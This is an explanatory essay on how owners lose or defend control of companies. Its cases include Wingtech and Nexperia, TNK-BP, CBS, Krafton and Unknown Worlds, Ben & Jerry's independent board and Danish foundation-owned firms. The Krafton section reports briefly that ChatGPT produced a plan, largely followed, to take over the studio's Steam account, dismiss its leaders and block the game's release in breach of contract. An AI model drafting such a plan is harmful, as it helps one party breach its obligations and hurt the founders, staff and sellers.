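In May 2026 Wingtech sued the Dutch company Nexperia and three of its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) notes that the freeze came before any trial.

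Nexperia (2026) responded on 31 August that the freeze would not disturb its business because it affected only Chinese entities "over which Nexperia B.V. has no control" and which played no part in its current operations. Owners don't usually publicise a loss of control, but customers in Europe needed reassurance that a judge in Dongguan couldn't interrupt their deliveries.

The courts then began issuing orders against each other:

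1. On 2 November the Dongguan court made an order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia selling intellectual property or assets.
2. The same day a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from relying, within the EU, on a Chinese judgment limiting Nexperia's intellectual property rights. The Dutch company is the registered owner of the group's patents and trademarks worldwide, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).
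3. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. One demanded an end to the Dutch investigation, and the other demanded all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company, free of charge, if the investigation went on.

Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys the Chamber (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). That is about a tenth of the 24.38 billion yuan at which Wingtech valued Nexperia in its 2025 accounts, so it might be worth paying the fines to disobey. But Wingtech's main asset is in the Netherlands, where a court could probably collect them.

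Wingtech plans to appeal. It maintains that the ruling has no effect in China and has warned that anyone who helps breach the Chinese orders may be liable there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The Dutch court told Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's partnerships, including those with Tata and Polar. But a partner with business in China may hesitate to license technology that a Chinese judge has told Nexperia not to sell.

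The officials the Chamber appointed are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials privately proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest, a plan it called "expropriation". The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority or divide the company. One advantage of selling a majority is that it would take Wingtech below the half-share at which the American rule applies. The officials also argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries.

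### Two parents lose control at once

| Parent | Subsidiary | Who holds the votes | Whom the staff obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech | Nexperia's Dutch company | A court-appointed administrator, although Wingtech still owns the shares | The management in Nijmegen |
| Nexperia's Dutch company | Its Chinese subsidiaries | The Dutch company, although a Chinese court has frozen its stakes | The local management in China |

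Wingtech lost formal control, at least for now, because a court took away its votes. The Dutch company still has the legal right to appoint managers in Dongguan, but can't get anybody there to obey them. In both cases the parent lost the part of the business in the other government's territory.

Wingtech has lost less control in China than would be expected of a parent that owns the Chinese units through the Dutch company. The court-appointed officials say it now bypasses that company and controls the units directly.

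The accounts of both parent companies, Wingtech and Nexperia, show the damage. Sterling reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Wingtech had an accounting loss of 8.95 billion yuan on Nexperia. Wingtech's auditors could not vouch for its accounts, because Nexperia made up about 57% of its assets and they had no access to Nexperia's financial data. Nexperia had the same complaint about its own subsidiaries. It stopped consolidating five of them from 1 October 2025 and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). It published those results around the start of December 2026, eleven months after the end of 2025.

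Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. That figure overstates the effect of the dispute, because Wingtech had also sold its contract manufacturing business.

### TNK-BP, 2008

At the Russian oil company TNK-BP, officials put pressure on the chief executive, Robert Dudley, instead of dividing the business. BP owned half of the company from its foundation in 2003, and a group of Russian billionaires known as AAR owned the other half. BP never had a majority, so this isn't an example of a majority owner losing control. But the shareholders' agreement let BP name the chief executive, and it had chosen Dudley, an American.

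By 2008 AAR wanted him out. It complained that he ran the company for BP's benefit, employed too many of BP's expensive specialists and held back expansion abroad, where TNK-BP might have competed with BP. AAR didn't have the votes to remove him on its own. Over the next few months, though, his position became impossible:

- In March the security service searched the company's Moscow offices and charged an employee with industrial espionage.
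- A small shareholder in a subsidiary sued over 148 specialists on loan from BP, and a Siberian court barred them from working.
- Labour inspectors and tax investigators questioned Dudley.
- AAR disputed that he still had a valid employment contract, which he needed to renew his visa.

Dudley left Russia in July, complaining of "sustained harassment", and tried to run the company from a secret location abroad. In August a Moscow court disqualified him from his post for two years over breaches of labour law. The Russian government called the affair a dispute between shareholders, and AAR denied organising the pressure. Nobody has established who coordinated it, if anyone did. Each of these officials had an apparently lawful reason to act, and together they achieved what AAR couldn't by voting.

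The partners settled in September 2008. They agreed that Dudley would leave by the end of the year and that BP would nominate a successor who spoke Russian and knew Russian business. Each side would have four directors, alongside three independent directors. BP kept its right to nominate the chief executive, but the right turned out to matter little, because the company's chairman, Mikhail Fridman of AAR, ran it as interim chief executive from 2009 to 2012.

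The shareholders' agreement was more effective outside Russia. In 2011 BP agreed to swap shares with the state oil company Rosneft and explore the Arctic with it, and Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, publicly welcomed the plan. AAR argued that BP had promised to pursue Russian projects through TNK-BP. The High Court in London and an arbitration tribunal stopped the deal. The Russian government's support couldn't save it, because BP had to obey an English court.

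BP also did well financially. It had invested about $8 billion in TNK-BP and received roughly $19 billion in dividends by the time Rosneft bought the whole venture in March 2013. BP got about $12.5 billion in cash for its half, plus shares that raised its stake in Rosneft to 19.75%. AAR got about $28 billion in cash.

The equal shares help to explain why BP kept receiving dividends from TNK-BP even after losing its chief executive there. AAR could not cut BP's dividends without cutting its own. Zong Qinghou, by contrast, had companies of his own that could sell the same drinks as Danone's joint venture. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, however, BP announced that it would give up its Rosneft stake and wrote the stake's value down to nothing.

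### Commercial, financial and state support

*Commercial support*, which comes from customers and suppliers, keeps a business running, but the two sides in a dispute can often find substitutes given time, as both halves of Nexperia did. It can also go to both sides, since some customers could buy from Nijmegen and Dongguan at once. A boycott like the one at Market Basket is unusual.

*Financial support* comes from lenders and investors, and mostly provides that time. Nexperia mentioned continued support from external financing partners in its results for the first quarter of 2026, and by September it had $446 million in cash. Without that money it would have struggled to pay for new packaging lines while its revenue was down. An investor can also fund the people who leave, as Electronic Arts did for the developers dismissed by Activision, or offer them jobs, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's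 crisis in 2023.

*State support* covers permits, visas, entries in registers and the enforcement of court orders. It usually takes effect fastest, and nobody else can supply it. A carmaker can look for another chipmaker, but only the Chinese government can allow an export from Dongguan. State support can also disappear quickly, because officials can trade it for other things they want. The Dutch minister gave up his order as a gesture to Beijing while the dispute it concerned was still going on. Sometimes state support lasts much longer, as when Germany took control of two Rosneft subsidiaries after the invasion of Ukraine, a precedent that ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) mentions.

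### What an owner can secure by contract

| Support | What a contract can secure | What it can't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Deliveries for a fixed period, a second supplier, a named person whose orders count | Renewal, or a customer's trust in the new managers |
| Financial | A committed credit line, two signatures on large payments, money held by a third party | New investment after the commitment ends |
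| State | Compensation in some cases, if an investment treaty or insurance policy covers the loss | Visas, export licences, registration or local enforcement |

Most commercial contracts don't settle whose instructions a supplier should follow in this kind of dispute, because the supplier's agreement is with the company and both sides claim to be the company. An owner is safer if it also signs the agreement and the supplier promises to follow the owner's instructions when they conflict with the managers'. Banks can make a similar promise about an account. Even then, a supplier may break the contract and pay damages if it thinks the managers will win and remember who helped them.

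Contracts can also favour managers. Investment funds often have a *key-person clause*, which lets investors stop putting in money if a named manager leaves. A lender may have the right to demand early repayment if a company changes its chief executive. An owner who dismisses such a manager can therefore lose funding under terms the company agreed to. An owner would be wise to check for these clauses before the board votes.

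Governments seldom promise in advance how they will use their powers. At Nexperia, it was the company that had made commitments to the Dutch ministry, and the judges counted its failure to keep them against Zhang. A foreign owner may win compensation under an investment treaty, but this usually takes years and doesn't restore its control.

An owner can depend less on officials who may turn against it. A chief executive who is a citizen of the country can't lose his visa, so Dudley's successor did not face that risk. Arm China's owners put forward candidates with local standing before Shenzhen registered one. A company can also carry out each stage of production in more than one country. Nexperia had packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines before October 2025, and it would have taken far longer to recover without them. Such spare capacity is expensive, however, and looks wasteful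 when nothing disrupts production.

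## Changing or going around the rules that give control

An owner's right to choose directors comes from a document, usually the organisation's *charter* (its founding document, also called its articles of incorporation), its *bylaws* (the more detailed rules under the charter) or a contract. Anyone who can change that document can end the owner's control without disobeying an order. They can also leave the document unchanged and issue new votes to other people, rely on a contract that gives the decision to somebody else, or sell what the owner's right protects. Owners can use the same methods against a subsidiary that has rights of its own.

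### Baylor University, 1990

Until 1990, the Baptist General Convention of Texas, an association of the state's Baptist churches, elected the trustees of Baylor University. During the 1980s, conservatives took over the national Southern Baptist Convention by winning its presidency year after year and using the president's appointments to change the boards of its seminaries. Baylor's president, Herbert Reynolds, feared they would do the same in Texas.

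Baylor's charter gave the convention the right to elect trustees, but the university's lawyers concluded that the trustees could amend the charter without the convention's consent. On 21 September 1990 the trustees voted 30 to 7 to transfer control of the university to a new board of regents. The convention would elect a quarter of the regents, and the board would choose the rest.

The convention had chosen those trustees, and chosen loyal people, but this didn't protect it because most of them thought they were saving Baylor from the convention's next leaders. To win in court, the convention would have needed a right to consent to charter changes, and the lawyers couldn't find one in the charter. In November 1991 its delegates accepted an agreement that left it with a quarter of the board seats.

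A clause requiring a parent body's consent to amendments can make a large difference. In 2000 and 2001, five Baptist institutions in Missouri gave themselves the power to choose their own trustees, and the state convention sued. It lost against Windermere, a conference centre whose articles didn't require the convention's consent to amendments. It won against the Missouri Baptist Foundation, whose articles did require it, but this took well over a decade.

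### Southern Methodist University, 2019 to 2025

The articles of Southern Methodist University in Dallas, unlike Baylor's, required approval from a regional conference of the United Methodist Church for any amendment. They also gave the conference ownership and control of the university. In November 2019 the trustees deleted these provisions without asking the conference.

Earlier that year the church's worldwide assembly had voted to keep and tighten its bans on same-sex weddings and gay clergy, and the church looked likely to split. The university said the change was meant to make clear that its own board governed it, whatever happened to the church.

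The conference sued in December 2019. The university mainly argued that the conference had no right to sue because it wasn't a member of the nonprofit corporation. A trial judge dismissed most of the claims, but an appeals court revived them in 2023. On 27 June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the conference could sue to enforce its rights under the articles and for breach of contract. It rejected a separate claim that the university had knowingly filed a false document with the state, and sent the rest of the case back to the trial court.

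The conference needed more than five years to establish that it was allowed to argue its case, and the trustees ran the university under the new articles throughout. Even if the conference eventually wins, it will have to govern people who are used to running the university without it.

### CBS and National Amusements, 2018

A board that can't change an owner's rights may still be able to dilute its votes by issuing new voting shares. Suppose a company has 40 million voting shares and 340 million non-voting shares. One family holds 32 million voting shares and 8 million non-voting shares, which gives it 80% of the votes and about 10.5% of the company. The board then gives every shareholder one new voting share for every two shares they hold. The family receives 20 million of the 190 million new shares. It still owns about 10.5% of the company, but its share of the votes falls to about 23%.

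The American broadcaster CBS tried almost exactly this in 2018. National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, had about 80% of the votes in CBS and about 10% of its shares by value. Shari Redstone, who ran National Amusements, wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, another company the family controlled. A committee of independent CBS directors thought the merger was bad for the other shareholders and feared she would replace the board to push it through.

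On 14 May the committee asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from interfering while the board voted on a special dividend of voting shares. The dividend would have cut the family's share of the votes to about 20%. Two days later National Amusements used its majority to change the CBS bylaws so that any dividend needed the support of 90% of the directors. On 17 May the court refused the committee's request. The judge, Andre Bouchard, saw a tension between a majority owner's right to protect its control and directors' power to protect other shareholders from that owner. But he saw no need for an emergency order, because he could deal with any unlawful act by National Amusements afterwards.

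The CBS board approved the dividend that evening by 11 votes to 3, subject to the court's approval. That was 79% of the vote, less than the new bylaw required, so the dividend could be valid only if the court found the bylaw invalid.

The question was never answered, because the two sides settled on 9 September, the day CBS's chief executive, Leslie Moonves, left over accusations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. CBS withdrew the dividend, six directors left, and National Amusements promised not to propose a merger with Viacom for two years unless independent directors asked for one. The family kept its votes and still got its merger in December 2019, after a delay of perhaps a year and a half.

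CBS's directors could try to dilute National Amusements' voting control only because the company's charter arguably let them issue voting shares without its consent. An owner can prevent this with a charter clause requiring its consent to any new voting shares. Without such a clause, National Amusements had to rely on being able to rewrite the bylaws within two days.

### Krafton and Unknown Worlds, 2025 to 2026

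In 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's later revenue. It also agreed that the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and their colleague Ted Gill, who later became chief executive, would keep "operational control" for as long as any one of them worked there. This included deciding when to release a game. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as a felony or intentional dishonesty.

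The bonus gave Krafton a reason to delay the studio's next game. Under the formula set out in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the $250 million limit, which it would reach at revenue of about $150 million. In spring 2025 its finance team expected *Subnautica 2*, due that August, to trigger a payment of about $192 million. The team valued the studio itself at only $93.5 million.

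Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, worried about looking like a "pushover". A colleague warned him that dismissing the three men would probably not cancel the bonus and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which produced a plan for what to do if the two sides couldn't agree on a smaller payment. Krafton followed most of it:

- It took over the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, so the studio could not publish *Subnautica 2* there.
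- It posted a message to fans on the studio's own website without telling the studio.
- On 1 July 2025 it dismissed all three men and replaced them on the studio's board with its own people.
- The new board resolved that nobody could release the game without its approval.

A representative of the studio's former shareholders sued nine days later. Krafton had first said it dismissed the three because they wanted to release the game too early. During the case it dropped this reason and argued that the founders had secretly half-retired and that all three had downloaded company files. Cleveland was in fact working about four hours a week, mostly on a possible film, and McGuire had copied nearly 100,000 files. But the judge, Lori Will, found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. She also found that the men had copied the files to protect the studio's work,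 kept them confidential and returned them when asked. She read dishonesty under the contract as requiring a deliberate aim to deceive, and found that none of this conduct qualified.

On 16 March 2026 the judge ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with full control of the studio. She didn't reinstate the founders, because the contract required only one of the three to be at the studio. She also refused to give the men back their board seats, because Krafton was the only shareholder and had the right to elect the directors. Instead she barred Krafton from using the board "or any other corporate lever" to interfere with the release. She also ordered Krafton to return access to Steam, and extended the bonus period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence.

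Krafton could therefore appoint every director of Unknown Worlds, but those directors could not decide when the studio released its most valuable product. Krafton had given up that power in 2021 to get the deal. The contract also made it much easier for the judge to reinstate Gill instead of just awarding money, because both sides had agreed in it that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that the injured side could have the terms enforced.

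*Control Issues* (Magid, Bariso and Mo, 2026) compares Krafton's case with another in which the same court was equally strict about procedure. Phillip McNeill owned most of an investment company and sat on its three-person board with two executives, who had signed an agreement to vote as he did. He dismissed both by signing a document himself. The court reversed the dismissals because the company's rules required a board vote, even though he seemed certain to win one. A meeting would have given the two executives a chance to argue against their removal.

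Gill's return was short, and within days his side accused Krafton of leaking a release date to undermine him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026). Krafton replied that it had only been celebrating the staff's work and that Gill had full control of the release, Windows Central reported. An early version of *Subnautica 2* came out in May and sold more than 4 million copies, enough to trigger the bonus.

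By 1 July 2026, a year after the dismissals, the two sides had settled. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reports that Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to everyone at the studio and that Gill left by mutual agreement. His contractual right did not keep him in charge once the owner wanted him gone, but it lasted long enough to get the game released and the staff paid, which was probably what the sellers wanted most from it.

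### The Ben & Jerry's agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms of the sale in detail.

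Unilever owned all the shares but appointed only two of the 11 directors. The other nine chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of everything else, including finance, operations and the appointment of the chief executive, although it had to consult one or two of the directors in good faith first.

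The nine directors were *mission guardians*, people given power over a company to protect its purpose, even against investors' interests. But every employee answered to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen, so the directors had no staff of their own to carry out a decision that Unilever opposed.

For 20 years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors later said that in 2008 they had stopped the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by objecting that closing it would go against the social mission. They considered suing Unilever at times, but didn't.

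### Israel and the sale of 2022

Since the late 1980s, Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel and the territories it occupied in 1967. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, at its board's insistence and against Unilever's wishes, that it would end sales in the territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

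The two sides disagreed even about the announcement. The chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, who was on Unilever's side, had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted this promise and publicly accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement. Fried and Reiter say that Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live. If so, Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel as well.

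At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares or bonds, and Zinger, whose licence the board had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent ownership of the whole business in Israel and the territories, along with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand.

Unilever went around the board's veto by selling what the veto applied to. The agreement let the board stop "any action by the CEO" in licensing the trademark, but Unilever made this deal itself. However, the agreement also barred Unilever from preventing the board from fulfilling its obligations, so the directors had a serious argument that the sale was a breach.

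They sued on 5 July, after the deal had closed. In August a federal judge in New York declined to block the arrangement because they hadn't shown that it would cause irreparable harm. The Ben & Jerry's agreement, like Krafton's contract, stated in advance that a breach would cause such harm, so such a clause doesn't guarantee a court order. The two sides settled in December, and no court decided whether Unilever had been entitled to sell.

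### How the independent board emptied

The settlement led to a second lawsuit in November 2024. The directors accused Unilever of blocking four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, and of refusing to make donations it had promised to charities chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. An arbitrator had already found Unilever's first refusal reasonable. Unilever denied the directors' claims.

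In March 2025 the Ben & Jerry's board accused Unilever of removing the chief executive, David Stever, because he had supported the company's activism. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever had "informed" the board of the change, whereas the agreement called for Unilever to consult the board on appointing a chief executive. In June Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, complaining that the trustees had resisted an audit. Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's in September.

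Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands, and in December 2025 they became an independent company, Magnum. As part of the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The new bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign.

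That left the two directors the parent appoints. Magnum reportedly planned to choose a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge both changes, and the dispute was still open when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May.

The 2000 agreement had protected the nine directors from removal by the owner. Magnum changed the rules on who was eligible to serve, which in effect removed three of them. Whether this was lawful depends on whether a sole shareholder can use its power over the bylaws to defeat the agreement. CBS and National Amusements settled their dispute without resolving a similar question.

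### Did the guardians defeat themselves?

Fried and Reiter draw a general lesson from this history. Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because investors and managers wear them down. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for doing the job well. At Ben & Jerry's, they argue, the guardians caused "double trouble" by harming investors and also bringing about the opposite of what they wanted. (They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, and consider Anthropic safer because its investors can remove its guardians.)

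The boycott certainly hurt Unilever, but it is hard to say how much. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in July 2021. Unilever published disappointing results that week, and the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022. The report they cite connects his retirement to a failed bid for part of the drugmaker GSK and to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. The boycott may have contributed, since Peltz had told Jope to end it.

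The founders and former directors explain the failure differently. They say that the guardians used a power Unilever had granted them in writing, and that Unilever broke the agreement. Cohen and Greenfield publicly supported the 2021 decision. When Greenfield resigned in 2025, he complained that the independence they had negotiated in 2000 was gone.

These accounts can both be largely true, since one is about the guardians' judgment and the other about Unilever's conduct. But they differ on what would have happened if Unilever had respected the board's decision. Zinger's licence would have expired at the end of 2022, and sales in the territories would probably have stopped. Investors might well have suffered more, but the guardians would have got what they wanted. So the second half of the "double trouble" came from Unilever's ability to override its guardians, and guardians with secure powers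 would not have caused it.

Fried and Reiter could reasonably reply that guardians should predict how an owner will react. They suggest that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding. The directors had no control over the staff, the trademarks or the money, and they picked a dispute in which several governments opposed them.

The directors did get something. After the sale, the company said it would no longer profit from ice cream sold in Israel. In the 2022 settlement and a later amendment, Unilever promised at least $25 million: $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors later accused Unilever of breaking both promises.

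It's also unclear whether the decision was within the guardians' powers. Fried and Reiter argue that it wasn't, because the company's historical mission concerned causes such as sustainable farming and is "nonpartisan" under its articles. But the same articles commit the company to eliminating injustices in its "local, national and international communities", and the agreement allowed its aims to evolve. The wording was loose enough that Unilever and the directors could each honestly believe the other had broken the agreement.

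The evidence for a general rule is limited. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and only two of those had guardians whom investors could not remove. Ben & Jerry's also went 20 years without an open breakdown, which should count as some evidence against such a rule. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that guardians with a veto over one subject and little other control can start a fight they are likely to lose.

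### Consent, the right to sue, and speed

| Dispute | Whose consent the change needed | Who went to court | Time from filing to the first important ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baylor | The trustees' only, according to the university | Nobody; the convention negotiated | None |
| Southern Methodist University | The conference's, under the old articles | The conference | Over five years, on its right to sue |
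| CBS | Disputed | CBS and its independent directors | Three days |
| Krafton | The three executives', over the release | A representative of the former shareholders | Eight months |
| Ben & Jerry's sale | Disputed | The independent board | Seven weeks, on an emergency order |

A right of consent works best when it covers every way the other side could get around it. The Ben & Jerry's directors had a say over licensing the brand but no clear veto over selling part of it, and they were protected against removal but apparently not against new eligibility rules. Someone drafting such a right would need to check whether the other side could make it worthless through the charter, the bylaws, new shares, a merger or the sale of important assets.

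The right to sue is safer with somebody the other side can't replace. Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders and took over its board, but it had no power over the representative of the former shareholders, who brought the case. The Ben & Jerry's directors, however, sued in the company's own name. Once they had lost their seats, only the parent's appointees remained on the board, and they had no reason to continue a lawsuit against the parent. The directors had also accused Unilever of refusing to pay them during their first lawsuit, and few people can afford a long lawsuit against a multinational without pay.

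The value of winning in court depends on how quickly the court acts and what remedy it can give. Suppose breaking an agreement brings an owner 10 a year for five years, and the other side has an 80% chance of winning if it sues. If the court can only award damages of 40, the owner expects to gain 50 and pay 32, so breaking the agreement is profitable. If the court can reverse the breach at once, the owner expects to keep only a fifth of the 50, or 10, and its legal costs may well exceed that. But if the ruling takes five years and comes without damages, the owner keeps the whole 50 even if it loses.

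People can also use strong consent rights to block changes that everyone needs. Magid and colleagues describe a Delaware company that financed lawsuits and had two managing members, who both had to agree to every decision. They fell out over a salary and a budget, and their agreement had no way to break a tie. In March 2026 a court dissolved the company.

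## Foundations as owners

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a say over the brand and the social mission but held no shares. A controlling foundation is in a much stronger position, because no investor can outvote it. But it differs from an ordinary parent company in ways that can make its votes harder to use.

### A parent with no owners

Shareholders of an ordinary parent company can replace directors who neglect a subsidiary, but a foundation has no shareholders. The founder usually picks the first trustees, who then choose their own successors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) studies 110 Danish companies controlled by foundations and describes how the foundations' boards work.

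Members of the foundations' boards earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and their pay didn't depend on the company's profits. This makes them hard to influence with a rising share price. It also means they gain nothing personally from confronting the company's managers, so they may be tempted to avoid it.

Most of the foundations had very little staff or information of their own. Only 36% employed a chief executive, and about three-quarters had the same address as the company. In 39% of cases the foundation and the company had exactly the same board members, who were therefore supervising themselves. Most also controlled only one company, so they had no other company to rely on for income if a dispute cut its dividends.

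Denmark's state regulator checks that foundations follow the law and their charters, but it can't interfere in business decisions. It can replace board members only for gross violations, and poor management doesn't count as one.

In the United States the supervisor is usually the state's *attorney general*, its chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. He represents the public's interest in charities, and can sue trustees or ask a court to remove them or block a transaction. Donors and beneficiaries usually have little or no right to sue, so a great deal depends on what one office notices. These offices have many other duties, and trustees may hear little from them until a decision reaches the newspapers. (The attorneys general of California and Delaware later set terms for OpenAI.)

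### What the Danish research found

American foundations rarely control large companies, because a 1969 tax law generally stops them from holding more than 20% of a company's votes. Danish foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, so most of the statistical research comes from Denmark.

These companies have been about as profitable as other Danish companies, though economists might expect them to do badly because nobody can dismiss the people who run the owner. Hansmann and Thomsen mention some reasons for caution. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then drop out of the comparison. Foundation-owned companies may also earn high returns because they are short of capital and can afford only their best projects. Smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse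 than their peers.

Foundation-owned companies seem to last longer than others. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and estimated that 30% survive beyond age 40, compared with 10% of other companies. That comparison overstates the difference, because founders often transfer a company to a foundation when it is about 30 years old, and companies that fail earlier are never transferred. But among companies that reached 30, about 70% of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, compared with about 20% of the rest. Founders probably also choose foundations for companies they already expect to last, which would explain part of this gap.

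The evidence on dismissals is mixed. Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that managers left foundation-owned companies less often than they left similar companies, but this difference disappeared after a loss-making year. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study by the same researchers with a somewhat different sample, reported that losses made foundation-owned companies more likely to replace directors but not executives. Neither study could separate dismissals from voluntary departures. A low rate of departures could mean that the foundation is content with its managers or that it can't remove them.

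### Keeping some distance from the company

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundations do better than others. They gave each foundation a point for each of these features:

- It shares no more than two board members with the company.
- The company has outside shareholders. (This earns a point whether their shares are listed on a stock exchange or privately held.)
- It owns more than one company.
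- It has a different address from the company.
- Its charter includes a general charitable purpose.

Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the 5% average, and with 1.6 times the odds of replacing the chief executive. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the others. But those that shared none did worse than those that shared one or two. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument fairly well, because an owner with nobody inside the company knows too little to overrule its managers.

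Profitable companies may simply find it easier to list their shares and pay for a second office. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this by scoring 84 of the foundations as they were in 1998. These scores predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. This makes reverse causation less likely, although one year's profits are a noisy measure.

Denmark's savings banks are a cautionary example of foundations sharing board members with the companies they own. A 1988 law let the banks become companies owned by foundations, and required more than half of each foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only 6 survived to 2009. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011. The financial crisis would have hurt some of these banks even if the boards had been separate, and the banks had no admired founder whose work the trustees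 might have felt bound to protect.

Much of this research comes from one group with close ties to its subject. Børsting and colleagues list the Novo Nordisk, Lundbeck and Carlsberg foundations among their funders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also endows Thomsen's professorship, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Center for Enterprise Foundations*. The findings may still be right, but studies by researchers without such ties would be useful.

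### Fast-growing technology companies

These results may not apply well to a technology company that needs a lot of outside money. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth. Suppose a foundation owns 60 of a company's 100 shares, with one vote each. The company can sell only 20 new shares before the foundation's votes fall to half the total. If the foundation's shares carry ten votes each, the company can sell 560, but the foundation then owns only about 9% of the business. Investors who have supplied most of the money may make their next payment conditional on a change in the voting rules.

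Thomsen and colleagues expected foundations to be good owners for research-heavy industries, but in their data, large foundation-owned companies scored slightly lower than other large companies on long-term investment. The data on research spending were poor, so this is weak evidence either way.

The Danish companies are also unusual. Half of those in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had been owned by a foundation for more than five decades, and few could have lost most of their value in a week if a rival had hired their staff. In an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, Thomsen very roughly estimates that there are only 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies worldwide, and cites the small number of observations as a reason for caution.

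Profits and survival don't show whether managers obey a foundation they disagree with. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that listed foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social scores than similar companies. This is slightly more relevant to mission, but managers may also have wanted the policies behind those scores. Individual disputes between foundations and managers are more informative about control.

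### Hershey, 2002

Milton Hershey, founder of the American chocolate company, left his fortune to a trust that runs a boarding school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust held about three-quarters of the company's votes and nearly a third of its shares. The trustees worried that too much of the school's money was in one business, and in July they announced a plan to sell.

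*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company, according to Lincoln Daily News.

Factory workers, residents and former pupils of the school campaigned against the sale. They feared that a buyer would close plants, and many thought of the company as partly theirs. "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity," a local official later told Florida Trend.

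Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the local court that supervises trusts to stop the sale, arguing that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". The court granted a temporary injunction in September. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls this an outrageous reversal of trust law, since trustees are supposed to serve the beneficiaries the founder named, here the schoolchildren. The trustees voted ten to seven to abandon the sale rather than keep fighting in court, and the share price fell to $65.

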